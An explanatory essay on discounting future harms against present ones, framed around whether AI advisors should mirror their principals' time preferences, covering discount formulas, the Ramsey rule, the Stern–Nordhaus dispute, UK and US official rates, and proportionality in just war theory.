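# Should AI Advisors Weigh Near-Term Harms as Their Human Principals Do?

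## What does it mean to weigh a harm now against a benefit later?

An intertemporal choice is a decision whose good and bad effects arrive at different times, such as saving for retirement or building a flood barrier. Sometimes the early harm is an injury or a death, which the decision-maker accepts in the hope of preventing more later. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about how much the delay should matter. The makers of AI systems now face the question too, because people and institutions ask those systems for advice. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, note that language models, AI systems that learn from and produce text, increasingly handle decisions that weigh near-term gains against long-term consequences. They regard choosing the right attitude to time as a matter of alignment,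 the problem of making AI systems act as people want them to.

The *principal* is the person or body that an AI system advises or acts for. The *advisor* is an AI system that recommends a choice to the principal, who then makes the choice. A *third party* is anyone else the choice affects who has not agreed to it. An advisor *mirrors* its principal when its advice applies the principal's attitude to time or norms about harming people. It could instead try to correct that attitude, or keep to its own limits.

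In a hypothetical case, a water authority (the principal) asks an AI system (the advisor) whether to adopt a new treatment for its reservoirs. The treatment will seriously injure 10 people this year, but in 30 years it will prevent N injuries of the same severity. We assume for now that all the numbers are certain and the treatment costs nothing. How large must N be before the authority should adopt the treatment?

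### Discount rates and break-even points

If an injury counts the same whenever it happens, the treatment breaks even at N = 10. An authority that gives later injuries less weight needs a larger N. This weight is the *discount factor*, a number, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies the later outcome. Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* defines it as the most one should give up today to gain one unit at the later date. In the water case, it is the most injuries today that preventing one injury in year 30 would justify.

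The standard formula is exponential:

weight = 1/(1 + r)^t

Here t is the delay in years, and r is the *discount rate*, the yearly percentage by which a later outcome counts for less. The treatment breaks even when N times the weight equals 10, so N = 10 × (1 + r)^30.

| Discount rate | Weight of an injury in year 30 | Break-even N |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.74 | 13.5 |
| 3% | 0.41 | 24 |
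| 7% | 0.13 | 76 |

The last two rates come from American practice. The US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, issued new guidance on cost-benefit analysis in 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the office rescinded that guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, which calls for agencies to report results at both 3% and 7%. An agency appraising the water treatment would therefore report two break-even points, one three times the other.

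Under the exponential formula, the relative weight of two outcomes depends only on the time between them, so a plan that looks worthwhile today will still look worthwhile when its date arrives. Many people do not choose this way. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) describes an experiment in which the economist Richard Thaler asked people what later payment would be worth as much to them as $15 now. The median answers were $20 for a one-month delay, $50 for one year and $100 for ten years. These amounts imply yearly discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%.

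A *hyperbolic* formula fits such answers better, because it is steep over short delays and flatter over long ones:

weight = 1/(1 + kD)

D is the delay and k sets the steepness. With k at 0.05 per year, an injury in year 30 has a weight of 0.4 and the treatment breaks even at N = 25, close to the exponential result at 3%. The two formulas diverge over longer delays. If the benefit came after 100 years, the treatment would have to prevent 60 injuries to break even under the hyperbolic formula and 192 under the exponential one.

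An authority that uses the hyperbolic formula can also reverse its own plans. Suppose N is 20 and the authority decides in year 0 on a treatment that would cause the injuries in year 20 and bring the benefit in year 50. At k = 0.05, the 10 injuries weigh 5.0 and the 20 prevented injuries weigh 5.7, so the authority approves. When year 20 arrives, the injuries weigh 10 and the benefit weighs 8, so the authority cancels the treatment, although it has learned nothing new. Present bias, an extra weight on the immediate present, causes similar reversals. The New Zealand Treasury (2024) warns that a government that adopted hyperbolic discounting would need institutions that make its decisions hard to undo.

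It is less clear whether the hyperbolic curve describes choices over decades. When Frederick and colleagues left out studies with horizons of a year or less, they found no sign that discount rates kept falling as delays grew longer.

### Pure time preference and its look-alikes

*Time preference*, in the broad sense, is how differently an agent values an outcome depending on when it occurs. *Pure time preference* is the part that remains after setting aside risk, growth and opportunity cost. For example, if two injuries are equally severe, equally certain and equally burdensome to people in the same circumstances, and differ only in their dates, someone who minds the later one less has a pure time preference.

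Pure time preference can be a small share of an official discount rate. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the UK finance ministry's guidance for appraising public projects, sets a standard rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years. Of that, 0.5 percentage points are pure time preference, 1 point allows for catastrophic risk, and 2 points reflect the expectation that people will be richer. The water treatment breaks even at 11.6 prevented injuries when discounted at 0.5% alone, and at 28 when discounted at the full 3.5%.

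**Uncertainty.** Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the authority closes the reservoir before year 30, in which case the treatment prevents nothing. Even an authority with no time preference would then need N to be 12.5, because an 80% chance of preventing 12.5 injuries is worth as much as preventing 10 for certain. If the benefit instead faced a steady 1% risk of loss each year, the break-even would be 13.5, the same as with a 1% discount rate. Most risks are less regular. If the authority will decide in year 5 whether to close the reservoir, a benefit in year 6 is as doubtful as one in year 60. The philosopher Parfit (1983), in *Energy policy and the further future*, argued that we should adjust for an event's likelihood but not for its date.

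**Opportunity cost** is the value of the best alternative use of the same resources. Suppose the treatment costs £10 million, which the authority could otherwise invest at 3% above inflation, and that in 30 years each £1 million will pay for preventing one such injury by other means. The fund would grow to about £24 million and prevent 24 injuries without hurting anyone. N must then be above 34 for the treatment to be better, because it has to prevent 24 injuries to match the fund and 10 more to make up for the people it injures. This calculation doesn't make a later injury less bad. It relies on money growing when invested, and Parfit argued that the reasoning fails for goods such as health, because an avoided injury can't be invested to prevent more injuries later. Some official rates are nevertheless based on opportunity cost. The American 7% is an estimate of the return on private capital,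 and HM Treasury based its rate on private returns until 2003.

An extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. HM Treasury assumes that consumption per head will grow by 2% a year and that the value of an extra pound will fall at the same rate. This would be a good reason to count the treatment's later benefit for less if that benefit were lower water bills, but a spinal injury is no milder for someone with a higher income. The Treasury's guidance therefore leaves out the wealth effect for health and life and uses a discount rate of 1.5%, which lowers the break-even from 28 to about 16.

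*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report commissioned by HM Treasury, instead recommends applying a single rate of 3% to nearly everything, including health, and counting any growth in the value of health as a larger benefit. It suggests that growth of about 2% a year could be an acceptable default. On that assumption, the water treatment breaks even at about 13. An official who applied the 3% rate but forgot the growth would get 24, so an advisor needs to know more than a principal's headline rate to know how the principal values later injuries.

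**Irreversibility.** No later decision can undo the 10 injuries, but an authority that waits can still go ahead. Suppose the treatment has an even chance of working, a year of laboratory tests would show whether it does, and the delay does no harm. If the authority acts now, it prevents N/2 injuries on average and causes 10. If it waits and proceeds only after a good result, it still prevents N/2 on average but causes only 5. Waiting is therefore better however large N is, even if the authority has no time preference. Irreversibility can also favour acting quickly, for example if pollution is about to ruin the reservoir permanently.

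Researchers find these reasons hard to separate in people's actual choices. In the studies that Frederick and colleagues reviewed, estimates of the yearly discount rate ranged from −6% to infinity. One study asked people how much extra they would want if an institute that owed them money paid late because it was "temporarily short of funds". The respondents had lived through three-digit inflation, and their answers may well have reflected doubts about the institute and the currency as well as impatience. Cheung (2024) notes in *Time Preference* that someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow may simply have little use for a second apple.

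An advisor that tried to infer the water authority's time preference from its past spending would face the same difficulty. It would also have to consider whether a discount rate for money applies to injuries. People generally discount gains more steeply than losses, and Frederick and colleagues report that in many studies a substantial share of participants preferred to take a loss immediately rather than delay it.

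### Who bears the harm

The analysis so far applies no matter who the 10 people are. In the simplest case, the principal bears the harm herself. Suppose a householder with a private well asks an advisor about a treatment that will make her ill for 10 days this year and spare her N days of the same illness in 30 years. The same break-even table applies to her. If she discounts at 7% and so refuses a treatment that would spare her fewer than 76 days, she will bear the later illness herself.

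The water authority is deciding for other people. If the 10 are its own customers, it answers to them as constituents, perhaps through elections, and they have in some sense authorised it to make decisions about their water. That agreement is weaker than the householder's, because none of them has consented to an injury. They also may not be the people who will benefit, some of whom are not yet born.

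Now suppose the treatment discharges a chemical into a river and the 10 live downstream, in another district. They are third parties who have no say over the authority and get none of the benefit.

Official guidance similarly distinguishes constituents from outsiders. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's general manual on appraisal, defines the social value of a proposal as its value to UK residents. It advises that other discount rates may be appropriate for projects whose costs and benefits fall on people abroad, because growth and catastrophic risk differ between countries. This advice covers how much weight to give those costs and benefits, but not whether the authority may injure its neighbours at all.

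### Time preference and norms about harm

Whether the authority may do so depends on a norm about permissible harm, which an advisor could copy separately from any discount rate. Greaves distinguishes a theory of the good, which ranks outcomes as better or worse, from a theory of the right, which specifies what an agent ought to do. Discounting belongs to the theory of the good. Some theories of the right forbid an agent to bring about the best outcome when the means are unacceptable.

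Two authorities can therefore agree about how to discount the future and still disagree about the treatment. Suppose neither discounts and N is 40. One adopts the treatment because 40 exceeds 10. The other refuses because it holds that it may never injure people who have not consented, and it would still refuse if N were 4,000. A norm can also be a matter of degree. Under the *proportionality* requirement in just war theory, for example, the harm an act causes must not be excessive relative to the relevant good it is expected to achieve.

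A strict norm against causing injury and a high discount rate can lead to the same decision. An authority that refuses the treatment at N = 40 might be discounting at more than 4.7% a year, or it might have no time preference and require benefits to be more than four times as large as the injuries it inflicts. An advisor could tell which by asking about a version in which the benefit arrives next year. An authority that was only discounting would now accept, unless its rate were extremely high, while one that required the larger benefit would still refuse. Without that check, an advisor trying to mirror its principal might mistake a rule about injuring people for impatience, and then discount later benefits in decisions where nobody gets hurt.

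### Which questions are empirical and which are moral

Some of the questions are empirical: how many people the treatment will injure, how likely it is to work, how fast incomes will grow, what return the authority could earn elsewhere, and how a particular principal actually discounts. An advisor may know more than its principal about most of these, and it can say so without taking a moral position.

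Whether an injury matters less merely because it comes later is a moral question, as are whose injuries count and whether the authority may hurt 10 people to spare others. Evidence bears on these questions only indirectly. For example, a survey showing that customers discount at 3% does not establish that they should, or that the authority may apply their rate to people downstream.

Official discount rates combine the two kinds of judgement in one number. Freeman and Groom observe that some accounts of welfare set pure time preference at zero and treat fairness between generations separately. Other accounts allow a positive rate, but there are few good estimates of public preferences. They recommend keeping the UK rate of pure time preference at 0.5%, based on the best available evidence and expert opinion.

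## Should a harm count for less because it comes later?

Economists often build a discount rate for public decisions from a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper on saving by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician:

r = δ + ηg

The Ramsey rule gives the rate at which a society should discount later consumption, meaning the goods and services people use.

- **δ** (delta) is the rate of pure time preference.
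- **g** is the yearly growth of consumption per head.
- **η** (eta) measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra pound to them. If η is 2, the value falls to a quarter.

To derive the rule, suppose the value of an extra pound to someone who consumes c is proportional to 1/c^η. If consumption grows at rate g for t years, an extra pound will then be worth about e^(−ηgt) times what it is worth today. Pure time preference at rate δ multiplies this by e^(−δt). The combined weight is e^(−(δ+ηg)t), which is the same as discounting at δ + ηg a year.

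In these terms, the UK's long-standing 3.5% rate was 0.5% + 1 × 2%, plus the 1 point for catastrophic risk. In their 2026 review, Freeman and Groom found the growth figure out of date, because it was an average for 1949 to 1999. They recommended a growth rate of 1.5% and an η of 1.25:

0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% = 2.375%

They then subtracted 0.5 points for the possibility of economic disasters, which makes safe savings more valuable. That left 1.875%, which they raised to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance. They added 1 point because the benefits of most public projects tend to rise and fall with the economy. The result was 3%, half a point below the old rate, although they had left pure time preference unchanged.

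Of the three terms, g is an empirical forecast and δ is mostly a moral judgement. The third, η, is partly both, since it also reflects how much a society cares about inequality. Someone who adopts an η of 1.25 because later generations will be richer should, for consistency, also give a pound today about 2.4 times as much weight when it goes to a person with half the income. The UK had been using an η of 1 for comparisons over time and 1.3 for comparisons between people alive now, and Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25 for both.

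### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these numbers concerned climate change. The economist Nicholas Stern led a review for the UK government, published in 2006, which recommended large and early cuts in emissions. It put the cost at about 1% of world output a year and the damage from inaction at 5% or more. The American economist William Nordhaus replied in 2007 that the best policy was a modest carbon price that would rise over several decades. The two used these values:

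| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of £1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | £249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | £4,700 |

On Stern's values it is worth spending about 50 times as much today to prevent the same damage.

Stern chose δ on ethical grounds. He gave no weight to dates as such, and his 0.1% represents the yearly chance of human extinction. Nordhaus chose δ and η together to make the formula match the returns investors earn. He argued that if other investments pay 5.5%, a society that invests in emission cuts with a lower return leaves its descendants worse off than if it had chosen those investments. This argument is about opportunity cost and doesn't depend on pure time preference.

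Pure time preference (δ) explains only about a third of the gap between the two rates. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's δ and kept his other values, his rate would have fallen from 5.5% to 4.1%. The remaining 2.7 points come from differences in η and g, so two people who agree that every generation matters equally could still give very different advice about money.

For injuries, the growth term drops out, as it does in the Treasury's 1.5% rate for health, so the result depends almost entirely on δ. Suppose the water authority's treatment injures 10 people now and prevents injuries 100 years from now. To break even, it must prevent 11 injuries if δ is 0.1% and 44 if δ is 1.5%.

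### The impartiality argument

Many philosophers, and some economists, believe that δ should be zero. Their argument has three premises:

1. Equal harms to different people matter equally, unless there is a morally relevant difference between the people or their situations.
2. The date at which a harm occurs is not a morally relevant difference.
3. Some things that often go with a later date do matter, such as a lower probability or greater wealth, but we can account for each of them directly.

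It follows that the date should carry no weight of its own.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended the first two premises together, arguing that, from a universal point of view, the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd, 2021) quotes a more recent version by the philosopher Simon Caney, who compares discounting with discrimination by race, gender or class. Caney thinks need or desert might justify favouring one person over another, but that being born later is not a reason of either kind.

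The economist Tyler Cowen and Parfit developed the third premise in their 1992 essay *Against the Social Discount Rate*. They examined the usual reasons for discounting and argued that none of them changes in strength by a steady percentage each year. A single rate that stands in for all of them will therefore be wrong in many cases, and over long periods the errors become enormous. At 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. Even at a δ of 1.5%, one death today counts for about 1,700 deaths in 500 years.

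An official could respond to the third premise by saying that a standard rate is a useful shortcut, since nobody has time to estimate every risk separately. That may be true for a road scheme, but it doesn't support δ, because the shortcut works only as well as the rate matches the risks it replaces.

### Extinction risk

Stern set δ, the pure time discount rate, above zero because humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefits. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 90%, so a benefit in 100 years gets about 90% of its full weight.

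*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) separates extinction risk from the risk that an individual will die. In its model, each person faces a yearly death risk m and humanity faces a yearly extinction risk M. A purely selfish person multiplies the value of consumption in year t by (1 − m)^t(1 − M)^t, so both risks make her impatient. Someone who cares equally about all members of her family line, present and future, also counts births. If births exactly replace deaths, m cancels out, leaving (1 − M)^t. The extinction risk remains because no birth rate can offset it.

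A government that looks after a continuing population is more like the family line than the selfish individual. It should not discount the water treatment's later benefit merely because today's customers will be dead by then, as long as other customers will have replaced them.

Growiec and Prettner also conclude that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to invest in preventing it. Suppose a policy would remove a one-off 1% chance of extinction this year. If the risk after that is 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about another 1,000 years, so the policy saves 10 years on average. If the later risk is 1% a year, humanity can expect to last about another 100 years, so the same policy saves only one year on average.

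None of this supports discounting a harm merely because it comes later. A defender of impartiality can accept every step, because the adjustment is for the likelihood that anyone will be there to benefit. The size of the adjustment also needs evidence. The Treasury's 1% allowance for catastrophe combined extinction, individual mortality and the chance that a project becomes obsolete. If it were all extinction risk, it would imply a 63% chance of extinction within a century. Freeman and Groom observe that nobody had specified how much each risk contributed. They would keep the 1%, but to account for the way a typical project's benefits move with the economy.

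They also recommend the opposite adjustment for projects that pay off when society is in trouble. Their main example is pandemic preparedness, which benefits people when they are worst off and value the help most, so they would discount these benefits at 1.5% instead of 3%. A principal worried about future disasters may therefore have reason to give some later benefits more weight.

### How much the present must sacrifice

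If later generations count fully, there may be so many of them that their interests overwhelm ours. Nordhaus illustrated this with an imaginary flaw in the climate system that would reduce consumption by 0.1% forever, starting in 2200. He calculated that, on Stern's values, it would be worth giving up 56% of one year's world consumption today to remove the flaw. The sacrifice is so large because, with δ at 0.1%, the years after 2200 together carry as much weight as 824 years at today's weight. With δ at 1.5% and η still at 1, they carry the weight of fewer than four such years, and the justified sacrifice falls to about 0.4%.

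A similar problem arises with saving. In a simple model where all income comes from capital that earns a constant return ρ, the best share of income to save is:

(ρ − δ)/(ηρ)

With a 4% return and Stern's values, people would have to save 97.5% of their income for the sake of richer descendants and live on the remaining 2.5%. The economist Partha Dasgupta used this result to argue against the Stern Review.

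In 1999, the economist Kenneth Arrow took such results as a reason to accept some pure time preference. He thought it reasonable to ask that we treat all generations alike, but he believed morality can't demand extreme saving from any one of them. In his view, people may give some extra weight to themselves and those close to them.

Another option is to raise η in the saving formula. Raising δ from 0.1% to 1.5% lowers the required saving from 97.5% to 62.5%, which is still absurd. Raising η to 3 while leaving δ at 0.1% lowers it to 32.5%. Much of the apparent unfairness comes from asking poorer people to give up a lot for richer ones, and η is the term that accounts for this.

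Parfit's more direct answer was that if we believe no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount, we should say so and set a limit. A discount rate is a poor substitute because it also shrinks later harms that we could avoid with little sacrifice. Suppose a factory's waste will poison 50 people in two centuries unless the factory spends another £100 a year to store it safely. Nobody can plausibly call that an excessive sacrifice, yet at a δ of 1.5% the 50 poisonings count for about as much as 2.5 today. Arrow's argument supports a permission to protect one's own interests, but that permission doesn't make the later poisonings less serious.

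### The preferences people show

Nordhaus's use of market returns suggests a democratic argument that if citizens discount the future, perhaps a government that serves them should too. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, argues that economists should base measures of social welfare on people's actual preferences, and complains that economists often assume simpler, more selfish ones. People's actual preferences can include a view about which generations count.

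Market interest rates are a doubtful guide to how much people think later harms should count. Manski shows that, under certain conditions, a rational person who cares about fairness will make the same everyday choices as one who does not, because no single purchase has a noticeable effect on society. The same person might choose quite differently if put in charge of policy. Interest rates could therefore be high even if the public strongly wished to protect later generations. Lloyd cites two studies consistent with this. One found that people who were more impatient about their own affairs were less inclined to discount in public policy, and the other found no correlation between personal impatience and support for four future-oriented policies. A principal's impulsive spending therefore tells an AI advisor little about how that principal would treat people in the next century.

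Surveys can ask about other people's lives directly, but their results depend heavily on the question. Lloyd reviews a 2003 study by the psychologist Shane Frederick that gave the following answers:

- 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year.
- 80% preferred saving 100 lives in each of three generations to saving 300 in the present one and none later.
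- Asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to be as good as saving 100 this year, the median respondent said 324. This implies a discount rate of about 1.2%.
- 54% preferred saving 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 in 25 years, although the second option saves 10 more people.

The first two answers suggest a discount rate of zero, and the last two suggest a positive one. Lloyd points out that the 80% may have been voting for equality between generations, which is a different concern from time preference. Frederick himself suspected that respondents took the mere offer of a choice between lives now and lives later as a hint that they ought to discount. Some may also have doubted that a programme would deliver its promised benefits a century later.

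Even a policy based on clear survey results would reflect only the preferences of people alive now, because the people who will live in 2126 can't vote or answer a survey. Respect for present preferences can give an official a reason to use a discount rate, but it doesn't show that later harms matter less. Whether someone may be impatient about her own life is a different question, because she bears the consequences herself.

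### Special obligations

Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has used this idea to defend discounting in decisions that concern the whole global community. As Lloyd summarises the argument, that community's present members have a stronger duty to care for their closer kin than for more distant descendants, so policymakers may give more weight to earlier generations.

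Mogensen's argument rests on kinship, which is only correlated with time. Imagine two great-grandchildren, one of whom will fall ill at the age of 10 and the other at 80. They are equally close kin, so the argument gives no reason to prefer preventing the earlier illness, while a positive δ does. Lloyd argues that time is also an imperfect stand-in in three other defences, which appeal to shared community, to the fact that later people may owe their existence to our choices, and to the likelihood that later people will be better off.

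Lloyd's own argument is unusual because it treats closeness in time as morally important in itself. He asks us to imagine a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a bunker with two missile launchers. One missile will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 in 70 years. She can stop only one. Lloyd reports that many people he has asked think she should save the 5,000. He calls the view behind this answer Robust Temporalism. On this view, being closer in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save, and can require us to save the smaller number.

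Against Caney, he argues that nearness in time is a relation between the person who acts and the person affected, like friendship or shared nationality, and need not be a property that makes someone more deserving. Many philosophers already accept that such relations strengthen duties. He also doubts that weak imagination explains the bunker intuition. People may picture their own old age less vividly than their present, but they hardly picture 5,000 strangers today more vividly than 6,000 similar strangers in 70 years.

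This is a real challenge to the second premise of the impartiality argument, but it falls well short of justifying an official discount rate. A δ of 0.26% is enough to favour the 5,000, so the intuition gives no support for 1.5%. Lloyd also holds that discounting is plausible only if the weight of later people levels off above zero. If it levelled off at one half, for example, one death today could never outweigh more than two later deaths, however remote. Under the Ramsey rule, any positive δ eventually reduces the weight to almost nothing.

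His claim is also about duty. He says someone can judge a death in 100 years to be just as bad as a death next year and still think the duty to prevent the earlier one is stronger. Under Greaves's distinction, Robust Temporalism is part of a theory of the right, so a principal who accepts it need not use a positive δ when calculating how good outcomes are.

The bunker case is also about rescue, and special obligations seem weaker as a reason for causing harm than as a reason for choosing whom to rescue. Parfit allowed that a government may generally put its own citizens first, but not by inflicting grave harms on others. If fallout from nuclear tests would kill several people, a government could not justify moving the tests to another ocean by discounting the deaths of foreigners. The same reasoning would apply to a government that leaves leaking waste for people in another century.

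### What economists and philosophers believe

Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman and colleagues surveyed more than 200 experts, mostly economists who had published on discounting, for their 2018 paper *Discounting Disentangled*. The median recommended discount rate was 2%, and more than three-quarters of respondents found it acceptable. For pure time preference, the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%, but the most common answer was zero. Many experts recommended an overall rate different from the one they would get by applying the Ramsey rule to their own answers. Freeman and Groom, who worked on that survey, warn the Treasury against taking the rule too literally.

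Philosophers have a reputation for being stricter than economists. Lloyd quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's judgement that they are "nearly unanimous in rejecting" a positive rate of pure time preference. In a 2023 paper, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, Frikk Nesje, Drupp, Freeman and Groom put the question to philosophers and compared their answers with the economists'. The two groups disagreed about the components of the discount rate but arrived at similar overall rates, of about 2%.

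That agreement is useful for climate policy, where much of the damage is a loss of income, but it would not carry over to injuries. Suppose a philosopher reaches a 2% discount rate with δ at zero and a growth term of 2%, while an economist reaches it with δ at 0.5% and a growth term of 1.5%. The growth term drops out for injuries, so the philosopher would require the water treatment to prevent 10 injuries 100 years from now, and the economist would require 16.5.

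### The rates governments use

Governments disagree about discounting, and they change their own positions over time. The 2003 American guidance, Circular A-4, based its 3% rate on the return on long-term government bonds. By 2023, those returns had been lower for many years, and a revised circular replaced the earlier rates of 3% and 7% with a single default rate of 2%. A new administration withdrew the revision in 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, which recognises that decisions across generations raise special ethical questions and allows agencies to add a calculation at a lower, positive rate.

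The UK had used a 3.5% discount rate since 2003. In September 2026 the Treasury announced a cut to 3%. Parashuraman reported for Reuters that the Treasury presented the cut as a way to give transport and housing projects a "fairer hearing". The Treasury revised the Green Book on 28 October. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to reconsider the rate every five years.

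| Rate | Where it comes from | Value today of £1 million in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | US, 2003 guidance, in force again since 2025 | £131,000 |
| 3.5% | UK standard rate, 2003 to October 2026 | £356,000 |
| 3% | US, alongside 7%; UK standard rate since October 2026 | £412,000 |
| 2% | US, 2023 guidance, withdrawn in 2025 | £552,000 |

Changing the discount rate can change a project's apparent cost even when the project stays the same. In UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), an opposition MP asked how the cut in the rate would affect the cost of Britain's 99-year agreement with Mauritius. The minister replied that the payments were still £101 million a year in today's money and that only the rate used to calculate their present value was different. If we apply one flat rate to all 99 years, that present value rises from about £2.8 billion at 3.5% to £3.2 billion at 3%.

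For longer periods, the UK has used discount rates that decline with time. Under the earlier schedule, the rate fell from 3.5% to 3% after year 30 and to 2.5% after year 75. Freeman and Groom recommend 3%, 2.5% and 2.25%, with a full welfare analysis instead of a standard rate beyond 125 years. The rates decline because future growth is uncertain. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A harm 100 years away would then have a weight of either 0.37 or 0.008. The average, 0.19, corresponds to a rate of about 1.7%, well below the 3% midpoint. A rate that declines for this reason accounts for uncertainty about future incomes and involves no impatience.

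The rate of pure time preference, δ, remains contested within this system. CETEx, a research centre that made a submission to the Treasury's review, recommended setting it to zero. The Treasury had been asking officials to test very long-term projects with δ at both 0% and 0.5%. Freeman and Groom propose replacing that test with publication of the undiscounted costs and benefits for each period, so that people can debate fairness between generations openly. An AI advisor could also show any principal the undiscounted costs and benefits for each period.

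In the UK, health effects have had their own discount rate in some public decisions but not in others. Guidance on flood-defence grants in England, *FCERM grant in aid discount rates price indices and capping*, set a rate starting at 1.5% for risks to life, mental health and stress, and 3.5% for everything else. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the health service in England should fund. It discounts both costs and health effects at 3.5% and permits 1.5% only in exceptional circumstances, Maloney and Afentou report in *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate*. Preventing an illness in 30 years therefore counted 0.64 times as much as preventing one now in a flood project, and usually 0.36 times as much in a decision about a drug.

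Specialists still disagree about whether health should have its own discount rate. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a November 2026 discussion among consultants, Hayden Holmes argues, much as Parfit did, that people can't save or trade health like money. He adds that many people would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier later. Freeman and Groom, however, propose a single rate that would cover health as well. The cut in the headline rate alone doesn't determine how officials should now discount injuries, so an advisor to the water authority would need to check the health provisions of the October edition before using either 1.5% or 3%.

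## How does just war theory weigh immediate harm against distant gains?

A decision-maker can use a discount rate to work out what a later benefit is worth today, but she still needs to know how much she may harm other people to get it. Just war theory, the branch of ethics that covers when and how it is permissible to fight, has long included a limit on such harm, and international law now contains a version of that limit.

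### Proportionality and necessity

The proportionality requirement applies at two levels. *Ad bellum* proportionality, which governs the resort to war, requires that the bad effects of a war as a whole not be excessive in relation to its good effects. *In bello* proportionality, which governs the conduct of war, applies the same test to each attack. A country that is right to resist an invasion can still act disproportionately, for example by flattening an occupied village to kill one sniper.

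In *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel’s Invasion of Gaza, 2023–2024*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2024) imagines someone who can stop a murder only by throwing a grenade that will also kill 100 bystanders. Throwing it is wrong even if she doesn't intend their deaths and takes every precaution she can. McMahan thinks only proportionality can explain why.

The requirement also depends on who suffers the harm. People are *liable* to a harm if they have forfeited their right not to suffer it, usually by threatening others. McMahan (2015), in *Proportionality and Time*, distinguishes two kinds of proportionality on this basis:

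- **Narrow proportionality** limits the harm done to people who are liable to some harm. The limit depends on how serious a wrong they would otherwise commit and how responsible they are for it.
- **Wide proportionality** limits the harm done to people who are not liable to it, such as bystanders. The usual justification for harming them is that it is the lesser evil, which requires preventing a substantially greater harm to other innocent people.

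Harm to one person can count under both narrow and wide proportionality. A civilian whose taxes help fund an unjust war may be liable to some small loss, but not to death. If an attack kills him, nearly all the harm counts under wide proportionality.

Wide proportionality requires more than a net gain in lives, so saving two people is not enough to justify killing one. In the trolley problem, most people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. McMahan takes this as some evidence for a threshold of about five lives saved for each life taken. The threshold is higher if the deaths are a means to the end instead of a side effect. Consent also matters, so soldiers may volunteer for a mission that is likely to kill them even when the expected deaths would make it wrong for their government to order them to go.

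*Necessity* is a separate requirement from proportionality. In McMahan (2025), *A Reply to Statman’s Defense of Israel’s War in Gaza*, a course of action is necessary if no alternative would be a morally better means of achieving the just cause. Suppose it would be proportionate to kill up to 1,000 bystanders to free a province. One plan would free all of it and kill 800, and another would free nearly all of it and kill 200. Both are proportionate, but the first may be unnecessary. If the only workable plan would kill 3,000, it is necessary but disproportionate.

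### Which benefits count

The philosopher Thomas Hurka argued in his 2005 paper *Proportionality in the Morality of War* that some of a war's good effects carry no weight against the deaths it causes. McMahan (2014) notes in *Proportionality and Just Cause* that Hurka's examples include the exhilaration soldiers may feel in combat and the great art a war may inspire. An unjust aggressor's gains also carry no weight, however much the aggressor enjoys them.

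Hurka did not restrict the bad effects in the same way. In his view, causing a recession counts against a war, but ending one doesn't count in its favour. An economist who added up all the effects would count both.

McMahan once defended a stricter rule, under which a good effect counts only if it is part of the war's just cause or a means to it. He assumed that a just cause had to be serious enough on its own to make those responsible for the wrong liable to attack. He later gave up this argument, partly because lesser wrongs can add up. If a government censors the press, rigs elections, bans strikes and jails dissidents for short terms, its leaders might not be liable to be killed to end any one of these abuses, but might be liable to be killed to end all of them. He had also overlooked the difference between narrow and wide proportionality.

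None of these exclusions depends on when a benefit arrives. Hurka held that deterring future aggressors can count as a benefit once a war has an independent just cause, so even a benefit decades away can count.

### Past losses

Wars often last longer and kill more people than their planners expected. Suppose a government could stop a massacre of 5,000 people by going to war. If the war must save at least five people for each bystander it kills as a side effect, the government may kill at most 1,000 bystanders. It expects to kill 900. Two years later it has killed 1,000 and the 5,000 are still in danger, but reliable new evidence indicates that continuing the war would save them and kill 500 more bystanders.

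On what McMahan calls the *Quota View*, the government has reached its limit on deaths and must stop, even if it could now succeed by killing one more person. On the *Prospective View*, which he defends, the government should set aside the earlier deaths and compare the 500 further deaths with the 5,000 lives it can still save.

| | Killed so far | Further deaths expected | Lives still to save | Quota View | Prospective View |
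|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 900 | 5,000 | Fight | Fight |
| Year 2 | 1,000 | 500 | 5,000 | Stop | Continue |
| Year 2, if 3,000 of the 5,000 have already died | 1,000 | 500 | 2,000 | Stop | Stop |

The Prospective View can also require a government to stop, as the last row shows. With only 2,000 people left to save, the limit falls to 400 further deaths, and the 1,000 earlier deaths give the government no reason to exceed it.

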